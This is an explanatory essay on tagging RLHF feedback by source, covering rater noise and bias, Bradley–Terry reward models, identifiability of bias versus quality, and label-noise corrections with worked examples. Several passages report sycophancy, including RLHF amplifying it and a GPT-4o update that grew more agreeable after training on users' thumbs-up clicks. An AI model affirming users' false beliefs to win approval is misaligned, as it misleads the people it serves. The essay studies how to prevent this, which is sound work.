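# Tagging feedback by its source: can models learn from biased raters without inheriting their biases?

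## What does it mean to tag feedback by source?

Source tagging is a way of training AI models on judgements of uneven quality. Developers attach a tag (a piece of text, a special token or an ID number) to each training example to identify who or what produced or judged it. They hope the model will attribute a source's habitual errors to that source instead of learning them as facts about what makes an answer good. They can then use the model with the tag of the source they trust most.

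The need for tagging arises because good judgements are scarce and plentiful ones are often flawed. Developers of language models collect feedback from many kinds of rater, including crowdworkers, paid experts, users who click a thumbs-up, and other language models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a single human preference judgement costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A developer on a budget therefore ends up with many cheap labels and few expensive ones, and has to decide how far to trust the cheap ones.

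### From judgements to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to give responses numerical scores that match those picks. The developer then trains a second model, the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Users eventually talk to the policy. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they use the same judgements and so have the same problem.

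A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to picks. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. The score difference is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A. Training adjusts the scores until the picks in the data are as probable as possible.

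The formula has no term for the rater. Each response has one score, and every judgement pulls on that score, whoever made it.

The policy step then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the usual training objective, which maximises reward while penalising drift from the original model. The ideal solution gives each response y a probability proportional to π(y) × e^(β r(y)), where π(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small difference in reward can become a large difference in behaviour.

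### Noise, disagreement and bias

The developer wants judgements to measure true quality, which nobody observes directly. They can fail to do so because raters are erratic, because raters legitimately want different things, or because raters consistently favour something other than quality. Tagging is a remedy for the third problem.

Raters' judgements are often erratic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above chance. The sample is small, but the results fit a common model of random noise, used in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), in which a rater judges carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise flips a coin.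 Coin flips move the rate at which raters choose the better response towards 50% but never below it, so with enough labels the better response is still chosen more often.

Some inconsistency is more harmful than this. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators' errors had cancelled out, removing them would have left the averages roughly unchanged.

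Raters can also disagree legitimately. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Whether such differences count as errors depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about facts, including what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the public. Source tagging makes most sense for the first two roles, because raters in those roles can be wrong. If the crowd has authority, using the model's answers under an "expert" tag overrules the people entitled to decide.

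Tagging feedback as "expert" can hide disagreement among the experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing for mental health, traces such disagreement to differing professional frameworks and norms, so extra labelling would not settle it.

Rater bias is a systematic tendency to favour something other than quality. A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) illustrates how it differs from noise. The simulated annotators make a fresh random error on every comparison, while the simulated AI teacher uses a scoring rule that is biased in one fixed direction. Collecting more comparisons averages out the annotators' errors but does not reduce the teacher's bias.

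A preference for length is perhaps the most familiar rater bias. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, the preferred responses were systematically longer without being better on the criteria that mattered for safety. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal work, annotators preferred the higher-quality outputs. The researchers then regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 such pairs. About 66% of the original preference advantage above chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because good legal writing deals with edge cases and details, which take up room.

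Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user already believes even when it is false, is the other standard example. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of responses in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They define the bias behind sycophancy as the average log-odds that raters pick the endorsement. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices, a positive average means that it scores agreement above correction, and that even light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters might favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own questions should be more biased than people who rate answers to other people's questions, and a tag that separated the two groups would be useful.

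OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added a biased source of feedback to GPT‑4o's training. An April 2025 update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

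Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Human data seems more biased than this rule suggests, given the results on length and sycophancy.

### A worked example

Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 unit of log-odds and is 200 words shorter. Experts ignore length. Crowdworkers see the same difference in quality but add 1 unit for every extra 100 words, which gives B a bonus of 2 units. Crowdworkers provide nine tenths of the labels.

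| Who judges | Quality (A minus B) | Length (A minus B) | Total | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | +1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Crowdworkers | +1 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Untagged pool, 90% crowd | mixed | mixed | −0.78 | 31.5% |

The last row is a weighted average of the choice rates: 0.9 × 26.9% + 0.1 × 73.1% = 31.5%. A reward model without tags has to fit that rate with a single score difference, −0.78, so it ranks B above A. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would only make the estimate of this wrong score difference more precise. Experts would have to supply more than half of the labels for the model to rank A first. If the crowd instead ignored length but flipped a coin half the time, the pool would choose A about 63% of the time, and the reward model would get the order right.

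Optimisation makes the problem worse. By the formula above, a policy that starts out equally likely to write A or B will write B 68% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 5.

A tagged reward model can score A one point above B under the expert tag and one point below B under the crowd tag. The developer can use the expert tag to get the preference for A, but for this one pair, discarding the crowd labels would have given the same result. Tagging helps on the many prompts that no expert rated. If the model learns that crowdworkers rate like experts except for a fixed preference for length, it can subtract that preference and keep what the crowd knows about quality.

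Real sources don't differ as neatly as those in the example. Experts and crowdworkers do reward different things. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) analysed 50 written justifications from each group and found that experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. But in *Style Over Substance* (2023), the experts favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did when judging helpfulness, so paying more for a source doesn't guarantee that it is free of a particular bias.

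### Where the tag goes

A tag can enter the process at three points. The oldest option uses it outside the neural network, in a statistical model of each rater's errors. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two versions, both built on Bradley–Terry. In one, rater k reports the choice implied by the shared scores with probability q_k and the opposite choice otherwise. In the other, a trust parameter multiplies the score difference and is negative for a rater who systematically reverses it. The form of the error model matters a lot. On the pair above, the crowd's choice rate is exactly the experts' rate reversed, so a "flip" parameter would fit perfectly. But on a pair where the better response is 200 words longer, the crowd picks it 95% of the time, while the flip model predicts 27%. A model with a term for length would fit both pairs.

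The developer can instead put the tag in the reward model's input, next to the prompt and the response, and let the network learn how sources differ. The tag can be more detailed than an ID. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) gives a rating model short descriptions of a rater's values, distilled from that person's earlier ratings. The earlier ratings themselves were the most informative about how someone would judge, followed by the descriptions and then demographic facts. A tag such as "crowdworker, aged 30–40" may therefore explain little about a rater's judgments.

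The third place to put the tag is the policy's own prompt, so the policy learns to write for a particular judge. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt and change the description when they deploy the model. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses a similar method but conditions on the verdict instead of the judge. The model trains with quality labels or written critiques in its context, and the developer asks for high quality at deployment.

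Tagging feedback by source requires knowing where each label came from, and often nobody outside the original project does. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets leave out annotator identities. For one of these datasets, it had to use each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for the annotator's identity.

### Choosing the deployment tag

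After training, the developer must pick a deployment tag, the tag under which the model will run. The choice that seems safest is the tag of a trusted source that appeared in training, such as the experts in the example. The training data includes real judgements under that tag, though perhaps only a few, and the model inherits whatever biases the trusted source has.

A more ambitious choice is to describe a rater better than any in the data. In one experiment, Harris and colleagues rewarded a model to varying degrees for agreeing with users' wrong sums, and labelled each prompt with the evaluator's suggestibility. They held out the lowest levels of suggestibility from training, then deployed the model with the label set to 0%. In the running example, this would mean training on one crowd that adds 1 unit per 100 words and another that adds half a unit, then asking for a rater who adds none.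 The model has to extrapolate, because the training data contain no example of the right answer.

A third possibility is to average over sources. *Choose the Right Annotators* summarises a version of this called jury learning, from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford, which models the people who labelled the data and lets the user select which of them to count. Averages work well when biases point in different directions, but in the example they don't. Weighting experts and crowd equally gives a score difference of zero, and weighting them by number of labels gives −0.8, which still favours B.

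Finally, the developer can drop the tag. If a random subset of the training examples had no tag, the model responds to an untagged prompt as the pool would and prefers B. If every example had a tag, an untagged prompt is unlike anything in training, and the labels don't determine what the model will do. Inoculation prompting uses a missing tag on purpose. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it at deployment, hoping the trait will disappear too.

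Three conditions must hold for any of these choices to work as hoped in the running example. First, the bias must be separable, meaning that the data and the assumptions the developer is willing to state must together determine how much of the crowd's preference for B is due to length and how much to quality. Second, the model must use the tag rather than ignore it and fit the pooled feedback. Third, the behaviour must stay tied to the tag, so that a preference for long answers learned under "crowdworker" does not appear when the model runs as "expert" or with no tag.

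## When can a rater's bias be told apart from true quality?

Tagged feedback can show how sources differ from one another, but not how far they all are from true quality. To estimate that distance, the developer needs an assumption from outside the data.

Write the score that source k gives response y on prompt x as

s_k(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_k(x, y),

where q is true quality and b_k is the source's bias. A rater from source k picks A over B with probability σ(s_k(A) − s_k(B)), so the labels are evidence about the sum and not about its two parts. Now take any function h of the prompt and response, add it to quality and subtract it from every source's bias:

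(q + h) + (b_k − h) = q + b_k.

All the scores stay the same, and so do all the predictions. No quantity of labels can favour one version over the other. The data can determine the difference between two sources, because s_1 − s_2 = b_1 − b_2 whatever h is. (Comparisons also leave each source's scores free to shift by a constant on each prompt, but that never changes which response wins.)

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, point out the same substitution for a student model that learns from several weaker supervisors, and show that it affects how much the student should rely on each one. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same labels from two supervisors, but different true answers. The student should put 5/8 of its weight on the first supervisor in one world and 3/8 in the other. Without some clean labels, the developer cannot tell which world they are in,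 even with unlimited unlabelled data and unlimited trial students.

### Two crowds and no experts

Take the running example without the experts. Response A is still 1 unit better than B and 200 words shorter. One crowd adds 1 unit per 100 words, as before, and a second crowd adds 0.5. The first crowd picks A 27% of the time. The second crowd's length bonus exactly cancels A's advantage, so it picks A half the time. Over many pairs of different lengths, the developer can correctly conclude that the first crowd adds 0.5 units per 100 words more than the second. The size of either bias is another matter:

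| True value of 100 extra words | First crowd's bias per 100 words | Second crowd's bias per 100 words | Quality (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Every row predicts both crowds' choices exactly, so more labels from these crowds would not show which row is true. The top row is the truth in this example, but in the other rows B is as good as A or better. A pure length bias cancels when two answers are equally long, so the developer can still learn which of them is better. The labels don't determine the trade-off between length and everything else, and optimisation will magnify any mistake the developer makes in setting it.

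Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this result for preference data. In their model, each annotator adds a personal constant to the score of any response with a declared attribute, such as being long or containing Markdown formatting. If the annotators' work overlaps enough, the votes determine the differences between these constants but not their average. The developer can lower all the constants by c and raise the reward for the attribute by c without changing any predicted judgement.

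### What tags add and what they leave open

A tagged reward model can still predict each source correctly, because it only has to learn the sums s_1 and s_2, not their individual terms.

Tags supply information that an untagged pool lacks. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, without annotator information, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward across different types of user. Suppose nine raters in ten prefer B by 0.3 units and the tenth prefers A by 5. The average favours A by 0.23 units, but the pooled raters pick A only 48% of the time, just as they would if everyone mildly preferred B. With tags, the developer can estimate each group's scores and then average them. Tags can also remove contradictions. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in which pooled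 raters prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. No single set of scores fits that pattern, although each group of raters may rank the responses consistently.

But at deployment the developer needs one answer, and picking a tag amounts to assuming that its source is unbiased. Using the second crowd's tag selects the row of the table where that crowd's bias is 0 and the two responses tie. Asking for an imagined rater who ignores length selects the top row, a choice that rests on the developer's belief that length has no value of its own. Harris and colleagues could ask for an evaluator with 0% suggestibility because they had set every evaluator's suggestibility themselves. Developers have no such measure of a real crowd's bias. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice "a normative decision" that the labels do not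 determine.

In their experiments, annotator identities did little to help correct a shared bias. They ended each response with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured names of one gender and one race. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, raised the probability of names of the favoured gender from about 0.5 to 0.96. Adding bias parameters removed 81–95% of the shift across the two attributes and two models. One version used a single bias parameter per attribute for the whole pool, so it needed no annotator identities. It produced almost the same policy as a version with a separate deviation for each annotator, even though the individual estimates were accurate, correlating at 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases.

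Knowing the raters' identities made it possible to tell which raters were more biased than others, but the policy gained almost nothing from this. The shared bias went away because the method anchored the policy to a reference model that used each group of names about equally often. Treating the reference model as unbiased is easy to defend for names but harder for length, since longer answers are sometimes better. On data from 227 real annotators, the same method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added, but it is not known whether that was the right amount to remove.

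### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not separate what a person wants from the person's biases. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). For raters, R corresponds to quality and p to the way a rater turns quality into judgements.

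Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. In the most extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows the behaviour perfectly, so watching for longer does not help. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

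Armstrong and Mindermann then add a preference for simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour must be able to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
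- The person wants the opposite of what they do and fails every time.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of the behaviour. Whatever the sensible explanation is, reversing the sign of its reward and having its planner reverse it back gives a pair of about the same complexity that predicts the same behaviour. Simplicity therefore cannot even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

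The claim that a sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person with how the question is framed. The sign reversal does not depend on this conjecture. Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since complexity depends on the language and a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

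When raters share a taste for length, simplicity seems to favour the wrong explanation, because "longer answers are better" is one rule, while a separate length bias for each of 200 crowdworkers is 200 rules. With a single bias parameter for the whole crowd, the bias is also just one rule. Ferrara and colleagues found that gradient descent moves the average of m separate annotator parameters m times more slowly than it moves one shared parameter. How much bias a method removes can therefore depend on how its designer wrote down the same model.

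### Learning the bias with some help

People often agree when they judge one another's irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few such assumptions help. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's true reward on some of the tasks.

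Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated risks, and half also acted partly at random. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards. The researchers measured how much of the available reward an agent could collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

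| What the method assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Demonstrator close to optimal, bias learned | 86.4% |
| Demonstrator noisily rational, no learning of bias | 79.7% |
| Demonstrator optimal, no learning of bias | 67.0% |
| Same planning across tasks only, bias learned | 2.6% |

As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, the method recovered almost nothing without a starting point near optimality (bottom row). Consistency across tasks does not rule out a demonstrator who wants the opposite of what their actions suggest and always fails.

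Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own results. Replacing the neural network with an exact planner that assumed optimality raised the score for an optimal demonstrator from about 87% to 98.1%, a bigger gain than they got from learning the bias. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner scored higher for all six demonstrators without random noise, but it scored below 10% for two of the noisy ones and averaged 71.9% overall.

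These assumptions carry over to raters fairly directly. Knowing the reward on some tasks is like having trusted labels for some prompts, and planning the same way across tasks is like a crowd of raters having the same preference for long responses on every kind of prompt.

### Assumptions that make the bias identifiable

**A trusted source** can reveal a rater's bias. If experts have no bias, their scores are the quality scores, and subtracting them from the crowd's scores gives the crowd's bias. But cheap labels cannot fully replace trusted ones. *ABC-Align* analyses methods that use a small human-labelled set to correct an AI labeller without leaving any bias in the training signal. Unless the human and AI labels carry perfectly correlated signals, the variance of that training signal has a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, however many AI labels the developer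 adds. To get below this floor, the developer must accept some bias.

Li and Cai's results are more encouraging about how many trusted labels a developer needs. In their setting, which uses squared error and a linear student, choosing the best weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student's representation. But if the trusted experts also add 0.3 units per 100 words, that bonus becomes part of "quality", and the developer can't detect it from the data.

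More flexible models of judgement need more fixed reference points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a spread of possible rewards as well as an average. Doubling every average and every spread doesn't change the probability that one response is chosen over another, so comparisons alone cannot determine either. Both can be determined if raters also judge responses against two fixed thresholds.

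One option is to assume that the sources' **biases sum to zero**, which makes quality the average of their scores. This needs no experts, but it counts any bias the sources share as part of quality. In the two-crowd table, it selects the row where the biases are 0.25 and −0.25, and so ranks B above A. A developer can make this assumption without noticing by penalising the squared biases, because among all the shifts that fit the data equally well, the penalty selects the one where the biases average zero. The preference model in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a mental-health dataset annotated by clinicians, gives each annotator an offset and a slope, penalises both and keeps them within fixed bounds. This is a cautious way to smooth out differences between strict and lenient annotators, but it cannot detect a bias that all the clinicians share.

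If the developer knows that the crowds' only bias is a fixed bonus per word, the unknown function h reduces to a single number, the true value of an extra word. This makes the problem much easier, but someone still has to supply that number. Ferrara and colleagues offer two ways to do so. The developer can keep the attribute as common as it was in the reference model, or set a target, such as equal use of both groups of names. The first option preserves any bias the reference model already had, and neither removes a bias that the developer did not think to declare.

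A bias can even be informative when the developer knows its form completely. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone moving near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer learns which one is larger.

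If annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, a developer can infer how accurate they are from their pattern of agreement. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) sets out the conditions for yes-or-no labels, and counting unknowns shows roughly why they hold. Each annotator has two error rates, and the share of true "yes" cases is also unknown. With two annotators, there are therefore five unknowns but only three independent response frequencies, while with three annotators there are seven of each. Two annotators can be enough if the developer can split the examples into two groups with different shares of "yes" cases, which gives six unknowns and six frequencies.

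The developer must also assume that at least one annotator does better than chance, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout would fit the labels just as well. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) similarly requires that human labels lean towards the truth.

A shared bias breaks the assumption that raters make errors independently. That assumption is plausible for slips of attention but much less so for tastes. If three crowds all like long answers, they will make the same mistakes on the same pairs, and a model that assumes independence will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

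### Sources must overlap

Even a perfect expert is of limited use if the expert and the crowd never judge the same kind of thing. Suppose experts label only code and crowdworkers label only essays. If the developer runs the reward model on an essay with the expert tag to predict an expert's rating, the model will return a score, but no label in the training data constrains that score. The developer also can't subtract the crowd's bias from its essay ratings, because experts and crowdworkers never rated the same prompt.

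Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a very similar case. Half of their labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the reward models received a tag identifying the labeller's objective. Some prompts were ordinary requests for help, and others were attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers varied how often the prompt type matched the labeller's objective, then tested the models on matched and mismatched combinations. The ranges below cover three model designs, and guessing would score 50%.

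| Training examples with matching type and objective | Accuracy on matched cases | Accuracy on mismatched cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.1–68.4% | 53.5–54.9% |
| 90% | 64.2–68.4% | 55.9–58.9% |
| 80% | 63.7–67.9% | 56.7–61.3% |
| 50% | 60.9–66.3% | 60.0–63.7% |

With no overlap, the tagged models did little better than guessing on the combinations they had not seen. Better design helped only when there was some overlap. One model had an extra training penalty that discouraged it from encoding the type of prompt. When 80% of examples matched, it beat the simplest model on mismatched cases by 61.3% to 56.7%, but when all of them matched, it did slightly worse. Many of the mismatched labels were synthetic, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

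Not every pair of sources has to share prompts. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, the annotators only need to form a connected chain, where each link is two people who judged the same comparison between responses that differ on the attribute in question. A third person can therefore link an expert and a crowdworker who never judged the same comparison. This works because the model gives each annotator one fixed bias per attribute. If crowdworkers reward length in essays but not in code, a link through code can't be used to measure their bias on essays, and the developer needs overlap on both.

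A developer who pays raters can assign prompts to them at random, so that different groups of raters judge similar prompts. Feedback from users is harder to fix, because users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. The "medical expert" tag would then appear mostly on specialised questions, and the data would contain few expert judgements of everyday medical questions.

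## How do models of rater error correct biased labels?

Models of rater error treat each recorded label as a possibly corrupted copy of a true one. If the developer knows how often a source gives one label when another is correct, they can work back from the recorded labels to the true ones, using the source tag to choose which error rates to apply. These methods work well for careless mistakes and for mistakes that favor one label over another. A rater's preference for long responses is harder to correct, because the error rate then depends on the responses themselves.

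### Undoing a known error rate

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one by showing raters a response from each. The new model's response is truly better in 80% of pairs. When it is better, raters still choose the old one 30% of the time. When the old response is better, raters choose the new one 10% of the time. A noise-transition matrix lists these rates, with one row per true answer:

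| Truly better | Raters record "new" | Raters record "old" |
|---|---|---|
| New response | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Old response | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The new model therefore wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 of the recorded comparisons. To recover the true rate, subtract the 10% of false wins and divide by 1 − 0.3 − 0.1:

(0.58 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.8.

Lopsided errors like these can change which model appears to win. A new model that is truly better in 55% of pairs would win only 43% of the recorded comparisons, and the same formula converts the 43% back to 55%.

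Training a network on biased labels requires correcting the loss, the number that training minimises. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two corrections, which build on a method by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) for labels with two possible values.

The forward correction adds the raters' errors to the network's predictions. If the network gives the new response a probability p of being better, the developer converts p into the probability that a rater will choose it, 0.1 + 0.6p, and compares that with the label. The predictions fit best when 0.1 + 0.6p = 0.58, so the network learns p = 0.8. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses p.

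The backward correction changes the loss instead. Let L_new be the network's loss if the true answer is "new", and L_old its loss if the true answer is "old". Inverting the matrix gives these replacements:

- for a recorded "new", 1.5 × L_new − 0.5 × L_old
- for a recorded "old", 1.17 × L_old − 0.17 × L_new

When the new response is truly better, the first line applies to 70% of raters and the second to 30%. The L_old terms then cancel, and the average is L_new, the loss a clean label would give.

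Patrini and colleagues prove that the backward correction matches the clean loss on average for any loss function. For the forward correction, they prove only that the best possible network is the same as with clean labels, provided the network is flexible enough and the loss is of a suitable type, such as cross-entropy. Even so, the forward correction did better in their experiments on images and film reviews. One weakness of the backward correction is that it subtracts a term, so with cross-entropy, a network that memorises a recorded "new" can lower its loss without limit by becoming more and more certain of that label.

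Networks can also memorise errors under the forward correction. *Label Noise* (2023) points out that noisy labels set a minimum loss that a network can reach without memorising errors, and proposes enforcing such a minimum during training. In the example, a network that correctly identified the better response in every pair would still have an average cross-entropy of about 0.55, because it could not predict the raters' errors. A training loss below that means the network has started to memorise them.

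Both corrections depend on accurate error rates. If the developer estimates the 30% error rate as 40%, the formula returns 0.96 instead of 0.8, and at 20% it returns 0.69. The problem gets worse as raters' labels get closer to random. With error rates of 45% in both directions, the developer divides by 0.1, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

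### Finding the error rates without an answer key

The simplest way to find the rates is to check some labels against a trusted source, but Patrini and colleagues show that this is not always necessary. They assume that each class has at least one "perfect example", an item whose true label is certain. A network trained on the noisy labels estimates how often raters give each answer to that item, and those frequencies form that class's row of the matrix. In their experiments, the accuracy of this estimate limited how well the corrections worked.

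The assumption fits preference data poorly. Raters seldom make mistakes on pairs where one response is certainly better, so error rates estimated from those pairs will be too low for the close calls that make up much of a preference dataset.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method uses disagreement between raters instead. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe it as one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. Each rater has a confusion matrix, which is a noise-transition matrix for that one person. The method estimates the matrices and the true answers together:

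1. Guess the true answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater gives each answer. This yields the confusion matrices and the overall share of each true answer.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 finds one rater who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time, and that A and B start out equally likely to be better. The good rater picks A and the other two pick B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4, so A is better with probability 80%, although the majority chose B. In the next round, this item adds 0.8 of a correct answer to the good rater's record and 0.2 to the record of each of the other two.

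Multiplying the three terms assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, the method can ignore the best rater. Suppose an expert always picks the better response, two crowdworkers always pick the longer one, and the better response is longer in half the pairs. The method's first guess, the majority vote, is always the longer response. Measured against that vote, the crowdworkers are always right and the expert is right half the time, so the method ignores the expert and the next round changes nothing. If the first guess had been the expert's answers, the method would have kept those instead. But that solution fits the data worse, because it treats the crowdworkers as guessing at random, independently of each other, and two such raters would not agree on every pair.

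The method also needs many labels from each rater. A confusion matrix for K possible answers has K(K − 1) free rates, which is 2 for a choice between two responses and 20 for a five-point scale. Few raters in a large crowd label enough items to estimate 20 rates reliably.

Neural versions make better use of sparse labels because they take the items themselves as input. What a network learns from one item carries over to similar items, so not every item needs several raters. Tanno and colleagues (2019) train a network to predict the true answer, along with a confusion matrix for each rater that converts this prediction into a prediction of that rater's label. This is the forward correction with learned rates. Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer (2018) works similarly, with a rater-specific layer at the end of the network. At deployment, the developer removes the rater-specific part and uses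 the network's prediction of the true answer.

As with any shared bias, the labels alone don't force the raters' errors into the removable matrices, so the network could learn a typical rater's mistakes as the truth. Tanno and colleagues add a penalty that makes the matrices account for as much error as the labels allow. This helps with errors that vary between raters, but the matrices still can't represent errors that depend on the length of a response.

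### Carrying the correction over to preferences

In most preference data, which response comes first is arbitrary, so there is no "new" or "old" to make the errors lopsided. If mistakes do not depend on position, one flip rate ε describes a source. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the backward correction to DPO, which needs no reward model. When a rater records that A beats B, the corrected loss is

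[(1 − ε) × L(A beats B) − ε × L(B beats A)] / (1 − 2ε).

At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded order gets a weight of 1.33 and the reverse order a weight of −0.33.

For a single source, this correction can restore the size of a preference but can never fix its direction. If a response should win 80% of comparisons but 20% of labels are flipped at random, it wins 68%, and the correction returns it to 80%. Source tags make the method more useful when error rates differ. If a careful source flips 5% of its labels and a careless one flips 35%, the same response wins 77% of comparisons in the first and 59% in the second. Estimating a separate ε for each tag recovers 80% from both, so the developer no longer mistakes carelessness for a weaker preference.

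### When errors depend on the response

Return to the new and old models, and suppose that the raters like long answers. When the new response is truly better, they reject it 50% of the time if it is the shorter one and 10% of the time if it is the longer one. The average is still 30% if both cases are equally common. Keep the other error rate at 10%, and let the new response be truly better in 80% of pairs whatever its length. A developer who measures the average rates and applies the earlier formula gets these results:

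| New response is | True win rate | Recorded win rate | "Corrected" win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Longer | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| All pairs | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is right, so checking the overall win rate would not reveal the error. The other rows show a strong preference for length where none exists, and one gives an impossible probability of 1.07. Because the forward correction cannot output that value, it would push the network towards certainty that the longer response is better, with a reward difference that keeps growing throughout training. The correction does restore the preference for the shorter response, at 0.53 instead of 0.42, but it also widens the reward gap between short and long responses, which the policy step then magnifies.

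Using a separate matrix for each length solves the problem. The correction then gives (0.42 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.8 for one length and (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8 for the other. To use separate matrices, the developer has to suspect that length affects the raters' errors and have trusted labels for both kinds of pair.

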